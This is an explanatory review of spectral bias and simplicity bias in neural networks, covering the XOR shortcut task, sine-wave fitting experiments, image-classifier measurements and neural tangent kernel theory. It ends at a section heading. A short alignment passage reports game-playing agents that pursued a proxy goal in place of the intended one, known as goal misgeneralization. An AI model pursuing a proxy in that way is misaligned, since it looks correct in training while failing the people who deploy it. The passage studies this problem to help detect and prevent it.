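# Spectral bias and the order in which neural networks learn simple and complex functions

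## What it means to learn simple things first

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for "cat" against "dog". Training adjusts the network's many numbers, called weights, to fit a set of examples. Networks tend to fit slow variation before fast variation, linear rules before nonlinear ones, and averages and pairwise correlations before finer statistical structure. Simplicity bias is the general tendency of trained networks to favour simple functions, though researchers measure simplicity in several ways that do not always agree.

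Training works through a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the correct answers. For a yes-or-no task with labels y = +1 or −1 and a network output f(x), a common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which is small when f(x) has the right sign and a large size. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

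w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

Here L is the loss averaged over examples, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, or training step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Adam, another common optimiser, also rescales the step for each weight separately. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to see what the network could do after, for example, 100 steps or 10,000. The plain update rule has no term for simplicity, so any order in which the network learns functions must come from the architecture, the starting weights and the data.

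### Two cues for one label

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed how a two-layer network learns a small artificial task. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither number alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number equals the label in most training examples and is its opposite in a small share λ. Each remaining number is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

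The XOR of the first two numbers is the intended feature, meaning the property of the input that the designers want the network to use. The third number is a proxy, also called a shortcut or spurious feature, which agrees with the intended feature in most or all training examples but can disagree with it later. Minority examples are the training examples in which the two disagree, and they make up a share λ of the training set. If λ is 0.1, a network that copies the third number scores 90 per cent overall but gets every minority example wrong. If λ is zero, copying scores 100 per cent, and no training example distinguishes copying the third number from computing the XOR.

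People who say that networks "learn the easy cue" may mean that a network learns the proxy before the intended feature, that it still relies on the proxy at the end of training, or that its output follows the proxy when the two disagree. Each of these claims can be true without the next.

The claim about timing has the best support. In the XOR task, LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the weight on the proxy grows exponentially fast and overtakes everything else in the network. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) contains a similar theorem for a different kind of data, provided the proxy is frequent and strong enough relative to the intended feature. But networks don't always learn the two features one after the other. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), Qiu, Kuang and Goel varied the difficulty of both features. The network fitted the proxy first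 and the intended feature much later when each was a product of several inputs, but it learned both together when each was built from smaller pieces that a network can learn one at a time.

The evidence is more mixed on which features networks rely on once trained. In 2020 Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle, so that each predicted the label. They then tested trained networks with one half of the image shuffled at random between examples. Shuffling the digits lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling the vehicles did not affect it, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4 per cent accuracy. This held for four standard image architectures. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later qualified the result by finding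 networks that do use the vehicle in the same images. It did so by treating the top-ranked components of a network as its most important features.

In the digit-and-vehicle images the two cues never disagree, so a network can minimise the loss without learning the harder one. Minority examples, in which the cues disagree, make the harder cue useful for reducing the loss. Qiu and colleagues found in 2024 that a network given unlimited fresh data eventually fitted the intended feature perfectly, even when the proxy agreed with it 99 per cent of the time. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy on minority examples falls towards zero, but their theorem requires the minority share to shrink as the inputs get longer. For a fixed share, they report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR. The optimiser also matters. On a version of Qiu and colleagues' task with 90 per cent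 correlation strength, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that SGD relied heavily on the proxy while Adam made more use of the intended feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) that the quantity of data matters as well, because a learner moves to a more complex feature only once the gain in prediction outweighs the added complexity.

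Relying on a proxy is also different from obeying it. Qiu and colleagues observed that their networks split into two groups of units, one for each feature, so that the output is roughly a sum:

f(x) = a · (intended feature) + b · (proxy)

with both features equal to +1 or −1. Suppose a is 3 and b is 1.2. When the features agree, the output has size 4.2. When they disagree it has size 1.8, and its sign follows the intended feature. Such a network gets the minority examples right, yet the proxy still moves its confidence, from about 98.5 per cent down to 86. Nor does further training necessarily remove the proxy. With 90 per cent agreement and a held at 3, the logistic loss is lowest when b is about 1.2, because the extra confidence helps on nine examples in ten. Only if b exceeds a does the proxy decide the conflict cases.

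### Four ways to measure simplicity

The easier cue is obvious in the XOR task, but for real data researchers have to define "simple", and the literature contains at least four common definitions.

One measure of simplicity is frequency, meaning how fast the output varies as the input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, describe low-frequency functions as those that vary globally without local fluctuations. The tendency to fit the low-frequency parts of a target function first is called spectral bias, or the frequency principle. Frequency here is a property of the map from inputs to outputs. A photograph of grass is full of fine detail, but if every similar photograph gets the label "grass", the function is smooth around that photograph.

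A function can also be simple in the sense of being close to a linear rule, which weights each input, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's success at predicting labels can be accounted for by the predictions of a linear classifier. A network with a tangled decision boundary can still score as almost linear on this measure if most of the answers it gets right are ones the linear rule also gets right.

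Simplicity can also be measured from the data instead of the function, by the order of the statistics that a network uses. The order of a statistic is the number of input coordinates it combines, so averages are first order and covariances are second order. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) coined the term "distributional simplicity bias" for the tendency to use low-order statistics before higher-order ones.

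Finally, one can count the inputs that a network must combine before it makes any progress. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, call their version of this count the leap. For ±1 inputs, the target function can be written as a sum of products of inputs. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product adds when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible.

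These measures can rank the same two functions in opposite orders. One example is the product x₁x₂x₃ and the "staircase" x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, where every input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For such inputs, the number of factors in a product corresponds to frequency, because each additional factor is another input that flips the product's sign when it changes.

| Measure | Product | Staircase | Simpler |
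|---|---|---|---|
| Highest frequency present | 3 | 4 | Product |
| Share of variance a linear rule explains | 0 | 1/4 | Staircase |
| Highest order of statistic needed for a full fit | 3 | 4 | Product |
| Leap | 3 | 1 | Staircase |

SGD should learn the staircase much faster than the plain product. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, with d inputs, learning a function with leap k takes on the order of d^(k−1) steps, with a minimum of about d. They proved a version of this for a class of functions on Gaussian inputs. With 100 inputs, the product would take about 100 times as many steps as the staircase, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The staircase is faster because x₁ alone correlates with it. Once the network has found x₁, the term x₁x₂ becomes easier to find, and the same holds for each later term. The plain product has no simpler term to learn first, so the network has to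 find all three inputs together. A measure of the whole function's complexity can therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a network learns it, because speed depends heavily on whether the network can learn a simpler part first.

On ±1 inputs, frequency and order are the same number. On other inputs they can differ. Refinetti and colleagues trained a single artificial neuron that used increasingly complex statistics of the data while its decision boundary stayed a straight line. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accordingly treat spectral bias and distributional simplicity bias as related findings, neither of which is a straightforward generalisation of the other. However, when Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured networks with random weights by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility, the scores correlated closely. Even so, saying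 that a network learned the simplest thing first is incomplete unless we specify the measure of simplicity.

### An order in time and a built-in preference

Spectral bias and distributional simplicity bias are claims about the order in which a network learns things. A network can also favour simple functions without learning them first. Suppose we draw weights at random, with no learning between draws, until a draw fits the training examples. If functions that fit take up a share p of the possible weight settings, the search needs 1/p draws on average. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that in common architectures simple functions take up a far larger share than complex ones. The search would then usually stop at a simple function.

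In 2024, Teney and colleagues looked for this preference in networks with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting function. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, almost always produced low-frequency functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. The team also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, which shows that the preference depends on particular design choices and is not common to all neural networks.

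The preference that Teney and colleagues measured in untrained networks may not survive training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the starting weights in small image classifiers and checked how much the trained networks still differed. Under SGD with a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points across starting scales, although every network fitted its training data almost perfectly. The spread was 4.3 points under Adam and zero under a well-tuned SGD recipe. Starting scale is only a proxy for that preference, but the result shows that properties of the untrained network need not carry over to the trained one.

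### Why the order matters for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Proxies are dangerous because a system that has learned to pursue one instead of the intended goal can look perfect throughout training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports game-playing agents that scored poorly on levels where the true goal and a proxy goal differed, but were still competent enough to collect the proxy's reward, which was never used in training.

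If learning order determines the proxy, an early checkpoint would show which feature the network had come to rely on, and a designer could add minority examples or change the data before that reliance became fixed. Biderman and colleagues argue more generally for research that predicts outcomes from early training signals and intervenes during the run. In agents, the order of training itself may matter. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that what an agent valued under its first objective persisted through later training, and that reversing the order of the stages could change its final values.

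Some methods for removing proxies depend on when the network learns them. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as likely minority examples, and gives them extra weight in a second run. This works if the early network has learned the proxy and little else. Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 and found that it identified minority examples well when the proxy was much easier than the other feature. When the two features were closer in difficulty, the flagged examples overlapped poorly with the true minority, and the intersection of the two sets was always less than half the size of their union.

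## Low frequencies before high: the experiments

The clearest evidence for spectral bias comes from functions of one variable, where researchers can compute every frequency and follow each one through training. With images, they have to rely on partial measurements, and the results are less clear.

### Splitting a function into frequencies

Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of waves. For a function of one number z between 0 and 1, each wave has the form

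A · sin(2πkz + φ)

The frequency k is the number of full cycles between 0 and 1, the amplitude A is the wave's height, and the phase φ shifts it sideways. To find how much of frequency k a function f contains, we multiply f by a wave of that frequency and take the average. With n equally spaced points z₁, …, zₙ this gives

f̂(k) = (1/n) · Σⱼ f(zⱼ) · exp(−2πi·k·zⱼ)

where i is the square root of −1 and the exponential handles sine and cosine together. Waves of other frequencies average to zero, as long as n is large enough, so only the matching wave contributes.

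Applying the same formula to the network's output h at each checkpoint shows how well the network has fitted each wave. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, used the relative error

Δ(k) = |ĥ(k) − f̂(k)| / |f̂(k)|

which is 1 when the output contains nothing at frequency k and 0 when the wave matches in both height and phase.

### Fitting a sum of sine waves

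In 2019 Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The training set had 200 equally spaced points, or four per cycle of the fastest wave, which was enough to determine all ten waves. They ran Adam for 80,000 steps and used every point at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. Every 100 steps they computed what fraction of each wave's amplitude the network had reached, and they averaged the results over ten runs with different random phases.

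With equal amplitudes, the network fitted the waves in order of frequency, lowest first. A second experiment tested whether the network was fitting whatever reduced the loss most. In this experiment, the amplitude rose steadily from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. Squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so when a network outputs zero, the highest-frequency wave contributes 100 times as much to the loss as the lowest. The network still fitted the low-frequency waves first.

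Xu and his co-authors independently found the same order and named it the "frequency principle". They posted their results in July 2018, at almost the same time as the first version of Rahaman and colleagues' paper. One of their targets was sin(x) + 2·sin(3x) + 3·sin(5x), with values rounded to steps of 2. The higher-frequency waves in this sum again have larger amplitudes. Their network used tanh units instead of ReLU, and it also fitted the peaks from low frequency to high.

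Other ways of solving the same problem can reverse the order. In *Frequency Principle* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues solved Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics, both with a neural network and with the Jacobi method, which repeatedly recomputes the value at each grid point from its neighbours. The network got the low frequencies right first, while the Jacobi method started with the high ones. They then trained the network for a while and used its answer as the starting point for the Jacobi method. This combination reached a small error sooner than either method alone, provided they switched at the right moment.

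The order in which a network learns frequencies also depends on its initial weights. Xu and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network showed no clear order when its initial weights had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1. Its output fluctuated strongly before training began. Both networks fitted the training points, but the one with large weights kept many of its initial fluctuations between those points and did badly on test data.

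Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?*, studied shallow ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere and found that high frequencies can converge faster under some initial conditions or distributions of error. Zhai calls the principle "a tendency rather than a rule" on such domains. Part of the disagreement may come from how convergence is measured. Zhai compares how much error each frequency loses per unit of time, whereas Rahaman and colleagues tracked the fraction of each wave that the network had fitted. For example, if the error on a low-frequency wave starts at 1 and shrinks by 5 per cent per step, while the error on a high-frequency wave starts at 10 and shrinks by 1 per cent, the first step removes 0.05 from the low-frequency error and 0.1 from the high-frequency error. The high frequency is therefore converging faster by Zhai's measure, although the low frequency is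 still well ahead by the fractional one.

Rahaman and colleagues also tested how robust each frequency is once the network has learned it. They trained a network to convergence on waves of frequency 10 to 50, moved its weights a fixed distance in a random direction, and measured how much of each wave survived. Averaged over 100 directions, the high frequencies faded under much smaller disturbances than the low ones did. The researchers infer that a network can express high frequencies only with finely tuned weights, which take up a small volume of the space of possible weights. This fits the idea that simple functions take up most of that space, although the test only covers weights near trained solutions.

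### Adding waves to the labels

None of these calculations carries over directly to images. Each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a function of the image has 784 inputs. A grid with only two brightness values per pixel would need 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶.

Rahaman and colleagues therefore put a known frequency into the labels and watched its effect. They took two classes of digit, with a true target τ₀(x) of 0 or 1, and trained the network on

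τ(x) = τ₀(x) + β · sin(k·‖x‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the list of pixel values, β sets the strength of the noise and k its frequency. They then measured the loss on separate images with clean labels. If networks fit low frequencies first, slow noise should contaminate the output from the start, while fast noise should do so only later.

Stronger low-frequency noise worsened the best validation loss, but the strength of high-frequency noise made little difference. With high-frequency noise, the validation loss dipped early in training and then rose again, and the dip became more pronounced as the noise's frequency increased.

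To measure the network's spectrum at the dip, the team replaced sine waves with a set of patterns computed from the similarities between training images. They ordered these patterns from smooth to rapidly varying and concentrated the noise in the rapidly varying ones. The network's spectrum matched that of the clean target at around step 200, when the loss against clean labels was also lowest. The "validation" images in this version were the training images with their clean labels restored, so the result shows that the network fitted the true labels before the noise, but the experiment did not test new images.

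These findings partly explain why early stopping, or ending training when validation loss starts to rise, often helps. Xu and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with 300 noisy samples of a stepped sine wave. Test loss was lowest when the network had captured the main slow wave, and it rose as the network began to fit the noise. But early stopping will not remove label errors that vary slowly across the inputs, because the network fits those early too.

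### Data on a winding curve

The frequency of a function also depends on the path along which we measure it. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. A point at position z along the curve, with z running from 0 to 1, lies at the distance

R(z) = 1 + ½ · sin(2πLz)

from the centre, so the flower has L petals, and L = 0 gives a circle. The target was a sum of waves along the curve with frequencies from 20 to 200. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network fitted the fast waves. A classification version, in which the label was a single wave cut off at a threshold, gave the same result.

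On a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals, the distance from the centre rises and falls 20 times per lap, so along the curve it is a wave of frequency 20. As a function of position in the plane, it increases smoothly outwards. The network receives the plane coordinates, so it can produce the high-frequency wave from a low-frequency function.

A label that seems to change rapidly between neighbouring examples may therefore be easy for a network to learn if the data wind through the input space in the right way. The experiment also showed that the training points determine little about a network's predictions elsewhere. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights both classified the points on a 20-petal flower almost perfectly, but their predictions away from the flower differed considerably.

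### Measuring frequency on real images

Xu and colleagues represented each training image by its position along the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. This let them compute a one-dimensional spectrum of the labels and of the network's output. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, both a fully connected and a convolutional network fitted the low-frequency peaks first.

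This checks one direction out of hundreds or thousands, so the 2019 paper by Xu and colleagues added a method that averages over all of them. It splits the label y of each image i into a smooth part and a remainder. The smooth part is a weighted average of the labels of all the training images,

y_low(i) = Σⱼ yⱼ·G(i, j) / Σⱼ G(i, j), with G(i, j) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2δ)

so that nearby images count most, and δ sets how far "nearby" reaches. An image surrounded by others of its own class keeps most of its label in the smooth part. An image whose neighbours belong to another class has most of its label in the remainder. The researchers split the network's output in the same way and compared the relative errors of the two parts. For a wide range of δ the error of the smooth part fell faster, including in VGG16, a 16-layer network that was standard in image recognition at the time.

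Kiessling and Thor (2022), in *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias*, reduced the comparison to a single number. They chose a cut-off frequency that leaves half of the target's variance on each side, and computed

SB = (E_high − E_low) / (E_high + E_low)

where E_high and E_low are the errors that remain above and below the cut-off. A value of 0 means that the network does equally well on both halves, and 1 means that all the remaining error is at high frequencies. For a ReLU network on a rapidly varying target, the value stayed near 0.7 throughout training, so about 85 per cent of the remaining error was at high frequencies at any time.

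A network can reach a low training loss while missing the target's high frequencies entirely, if they account for little of the target's variance. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that high-frequency error often remains after the loss has effectively levelled off.

### Modern image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended the label-noise test to ten classes and stronger networks. The earlier test added a wave to a single number. For ten classes, they took part of the correct class's probability, spread it equally over all the classes, and made the size of that part oscillate from image to image. They trained a new network for each noise frequency and compared its validation loss on clean labels with its loss on labels that contained the same wave. The network had started to fit the wave when its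 loss on the noisy labels fell below its loss on the clean ones.

All six CIFAR-10 models showed spectral bias. They fitted the lowest-frequency waves almost immediately but never fitted the highest-frequency ones in 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given high frequency more easily, and a stronger penalty on large weights made networks fit high frequencies later.

The effect of depth is less settled. Rahaman and colleagues found in 2019 that adding layers to a network helped it fit a sharp spike, which contains all frequencies equally, much more than widening it did. But Kiessling and Thor cite later work by Xu and Zhou in which deeper networks seemed more biased towards low frequencies.

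The label-noise test requires retraining, and it alters the labels, whose effect one may want to study. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore also measured ordinary trained networks. They blended one validation image into another through 50 to 100 intermediate steps and recorded the network's predicted probabilities at each step. A Fourier transform of those predictions gives the share of high frequencies along the path. They averaged this share over many paths between images of the same class, and separately over paths between images of different classes.

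On CIFAR-10, frequencies between classes rose during training while frequencies within classes fell. Across the six architectures, whose test accuracy ranged from 89.4 to 95.8 per cent, the more accurate models likewise had higher frequencies overall but lower ones near each class's examples. More training data and better data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, also widened the gap between between-class and within-class frequencies. This makes sense for a classifier, whose output should stay steady across pictures of frogs and change sharply somewhere between a frog and a truck.

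Differences in accuracy may explain part of the pattern. If a network misclassifies one of the two frogs at the ends of a path, its prediction usually has to change along the way, which adds high frequencies. At 89.4 per cent accuracy, about 20 per cent of random pairs include at least one misclassified image, compared with about 8 per cent at 95.8 per cent accuracy. The association is therefore weak evidence that smoothness within classes causes better accuracy. The blended images are also unlike anything in the training data, a limitation the authors acknowledge.

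On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap between the two kinds of path widened during training in all ten models. But frequencies within classes fell in some models and rose in others. Most models had higher frequencies in classes with more varied images.

*Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2020) used a different local measurement and found that the overall share of high frequencies can also fall late in training. Zhang, Xiong and Wu gave random labels to 10 per cent of the training images, trained networks for 1,000 passes, and sampled each network's output along short random lines through individual images. The share of high frequencies rose as the network memorised the wrong labels, then fell, even though the network still remembered them. Test error, which had risen during memorisation,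 began its second fall at about the same time.

In a toy version of the experiment, the data lay on a line. The network kept adding high frequencies along that line to fit one mislabelled point, while its output away from the line became flatter. This may explain the result, because most test images do not coincide with training images and so can benefit from the flatter output.

### Fine detail within images

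These measurements all concern the frequency of the function, which can interact with image frequency, meaning how quickly brightness varies from pixel to pixel. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues held the function frequency of their label noise fixed and changed the direction in which it varied. Networks most readily fitted noise that varied along broad, slowly varying image patterns, which also dominate natural photographs. They could not determine whether the data, the convolutional architecture or both caused this.

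*Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) studied networks that learn to turn random noise into images. In its simplest test, a small network had to produce images made of one low-frequency and one high-frequency pattern. The network learned the low-frequency pattern quickly, but the high-frequency one never appeared during training.

### Does low frequency mean good generalisation?

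Spectral bias helps a network predict new data when the true function is mostly low-frequency. A finite training set determines a function only up to a certain frequency. Above that limit, many functions fit the data equally well, and gradient descent tends to find one with little high-frequency content. Xu and colleagues found in 2019 that the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are dominated by low frequencies along the directions they examined, so spectral bias usually helps on these datasets.

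The same preference can lead a network to the wrong function. Take a wave of frequency 9 and sample it at ten equally spaced points per unit. The samples are identical to those of an upside-down wave of frequency 1, because

sin(2π·9·n/10) = −sin(2π·n/10)

for every whole number n. Engineers call this effect aliasing. Both waves have zero training loss, and a network biased towards low frequencies will tend to learn the slow one, even if the fast one is correct.

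Xu and colleagues gave an example of this with parity, a high-frequency function that multiplies ten inputs, each +1 or −1. They trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs. A sample that small contains low frequencies that the full function lacks, and the network's output differed from true parity at almost all frequencies.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how much bias different tasks need. They let an algorithm design the activation function, the simple nonlinear rule that each unit applies to its input. For image classification, the algorithm produced a function nearly identical to ReLU and its common variants. For several other tasks, it found functions that favoured greater complexity and performed better.

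Even within image classification, the best setting depends on which kind of robustness one wants. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, worked with CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with text. They replaced the ReLU units in one version with smoother ones and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They measured the effect by changing only the broad patterns or only the fine detail of an image and comparing how strongly the output responded. This measures sensitivity to image frequency, which is only an indirect guide to the frequency of the function. They then tested the models on a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes, and on images with tiny alterations computed to cause errors.

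| Smoothness setting (1.0 = ReLU, lower = smoother) | Sensitivity to broad patterns relative to fine detail | Accuracy on newer photographs (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.2 | 41.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 90.9 | 40.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.4 | 28.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.3 | 26.6 |

The smoothest of these models gained about two points on the newer photographs and lost almost fifteen under attack. An older measure, based on how much the output varies as one image blends into another, was nearly the same for all four models. On a set of wildlife-camera photographs, which contain more fine detail, Chang and colleagues got the best average results with a setting of 0.9, compared with 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

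## Why low frequencies are fitted first

The order seen in the sine-wave experiments can be explained exactly for an idealised network that is very wide and learns by small gradient steps on squared error. The theory predicts how long each frequency should take to learn, and ordinary networks come close to its predictions on simple data. It also shows how to weaken or reverse the order.

### The neural tangent kernel

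Suppose a network f has n training examples with inputs xᵢ and correct outputs yᵢ, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors:

L = ½ · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Each step of gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the errors on the training examples, and those changes also alter the output at every other input x. If the steps are small enough to treat training time t as continuous, the chain rule gives

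df(x)/dt = −η · Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output at x changes with each weight. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures similarity between inputs. When K is large for two inputs, a step that corrects the output at one also changes the output at the other.

This equation holds for any network, but K usually changes along with the weights. In a very wide network, K barely changes because each weight stays close to its starting value, even though thousands of tiny adjustments add up to a large change in the output. This is called the kernel regime. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) reviews the result that K stays fixed throughout training in the limit of infinite width.

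With K fixed, the errors on the training points follow a linear equation, which we can solve by finding patterns of error that K rescales without changing their shape. These patterns are the eigenfunctions of the kernel, and the scaling factor λ is the eigenvalue. If the error contains an amount c of one such pattern, then

c(t) = c(0) · exp(−ηλt)

Each pattern shrinks at its own rate, whatever the other patterns are doing.

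For training points spread evenly around a circle, K depends only on the angle between two points, so its eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. On a sphere, they are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of these waves. The eigenvalue falls with frequency because K is large for neighbouring points. When the error varies slowly, neighbours have errors of the same sign and their corrections reinforce each other, but when it varies quickly, the signs differ and the corrections largely cancel.

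If λ = 1/k², for example, removing 90 per cent of the error at frequency k requires exp(−ηt/k²) = 0.1, so t ≈ 2.3k²/η. In units of 1/η, t is about 2.3 for k = 1, 37 for k = 4 and 590 for k = 16.

| Training time (units of 1/η) | Error left at k = 1 | Error left at k = 4 | Error left at k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 10% | 87% | 99% |
| 37 | almost none | 10% | 87% |
| 590 | almost none | almost none | 10% |

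The percentages don't depend on the size of each wave. This matches the 2019 experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, in which the network fitted the fast waves last even when they were made larger. Zhai's measure, the absolute error removed per unit of time, does depend on size because it equals ηλ|c|.

### Predicted and measured learning times

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculates the eigenvalues for a wide two-layer ReLU network on the circle. At frequency k, the eigenvalue λ is proportional to 1/k² for odd k from 3 upwards. For even k, it is proportional to (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)², which approaches 1/k² as k grows. Learning time should therefore grow as k². On an ordinary sphere it is predicted to grow as about k³, and numerical estimates for higher dimensions suggest about k^d for a sphere in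 d-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, doubling the frequency would multiply the learning time by roughly 1,000.

In 2019 the team tested these predictions by training networks on one wave of frequency k at a time, stopping when the error had fallen to 5 per cent of its initial value. They then estimated the exponent p for which training time grew as k^p.

| Data | Network | Predicted power | Measured power |
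|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Two layers | 2 | 1.94 |
| Circle | Five hidden layers | 2 | 1.94 |
| Circle | Ten hidden layers with skip connections | 2 | 2.11 |
| Sphere | Two layers | 3 | 2.87 |
| Sphere | Ten hidden layers with skip connections | 3 | 3.13 |

The agreement is better than the theory can justify, because the theorem behind it requires the number of units to grow at least as n⁷, where n is the number of training points. For the 1,001 points on the circle, n⁷ is about 10²¹, while the two-layer network had 4,000 units. The deeper networks had 256 units per layer, and the theorem does not cover them. A classification version, with a different loss, gave a power of 2.34. An earlier bound by Rahaman and colleagues is compatible with these results, since it only requires the learning rate of a single wave to fall at least as fast as 1/k.

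Not all the examples fit the predicted rate as closely. In 2019, Basri and colleagues trained a network on the sum of a wave of frequency 4 and one of frequency 14. It fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole function after about 22,000. The ratio is 440, whereas it would be about 12 if training time grew as the square of the frequency. The example confirms the order of learning but doesn't test the predicted rate.

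The eigenvalues also affect what a network does between its training points. In one of the 2019 examples, a deep network filled a gap in the data with a smooth, low-frequency curve instead of a more direct line, which would have needed some higher frequencies. For a single wave of frequency k and n training examples, the theory's upper bound on the expected loss over new data grows in proportion to k/√n, so doubling the frequency requires four times as many examples to keep the bound the same.

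The same calculation also turned up an exception. Each unit in a network usually has a bias term, a constant that training can adjust and that the unit adds to its weighted inputs. Several earlier theoretical papers had left these constants out. Basri and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network without them cannot represent any odd frequency from 3 upwards. We can see why by splitting the ReLU function into two parts:

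ReLU(s) = s/2 + |s|/2

On a circle, s is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, so s/2 is a wave of frequency 1. |s| is the same at opposite points of the circle, so |s| contains only even frequencies. Therefore, no sum of such units can produce a wave of frequency 3.

The researchers also demonstrated this in practice. They fixed the first layer of a 2,000-unit network at random values and optimised only the second layer to fit 51 points from the wave cos(3θ). The network passed through every point, but it used even frequencies to do so and fitted badly between the points. With ordinary training on 1,001 points, networks without bias terms failed to fit waves of odd frequency even at the training points. Such a network learns frequency 4 but not frequency 3, so a lower frequency does not guarantee faster learning. The speed depends on the eigenvalue for each frequency, and adding bias terms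 makes the zero eigenvalues for odd frequencies positive.

### Why smooth units favour low frequencies

A rougher argument does not need K to stay fixed. The review by Xu and colleagues applies it to a network with one input and one hidden layer of tanh units:

h(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · tanh(wⱼx + bⱼ)

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so it contains little high-frequency variation. When the weights are small, the error at frequency k contributes to the gradient for unit j in proportion to roughly

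|ĥ(k) − f̂(k)| · exp(−|πk / 2wⱼ|)

where ĥ(k) and f̂(k) are the amounts of frequency k in the output and the target, and k counts radians per unit of input. Even if the errors at two frequencies are equally large, the higher one has much less effect on the weights.

Larger weights weaken this preference because they make each unit's rise steeper. According to the exact formula, a tanh unit with w = 1 contains about 116 times as much of frequency 1 as of frequency 4, but with w = 10 the ratio is only about 4. This helps explain why Xu, Zhang and Xiao found in 2018 that a tanh network with large initial weights fitted frequencies in no clear order.

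Luo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, proved theorems about this idea for networks with any number of layers. The theorems cover the start of training, the end, and an intermediate period over which the loss halves. At the start, under squared error, frequencies above a cut-off ξ account for at most a share C/ξᵐ of the rate at which the loss changes, where m depends on how smooth the activation function is. For ReLU, which has a kink, m is 1, so doubling the cut-off halves this maximum share. For tanh, m can be as large as we like, although C may change with m.

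These theorems cover far more networks than the circle calculation, but they predict less. The constant C depends on the initial weights and the length of training, and it may be so large that the limit is informative only when ξ is also large. The theorems therefore show that sufficiently high frequencies contribute little, but not that a network will learn frequency 5 before frequency 10.

### What weakens or reverses the order

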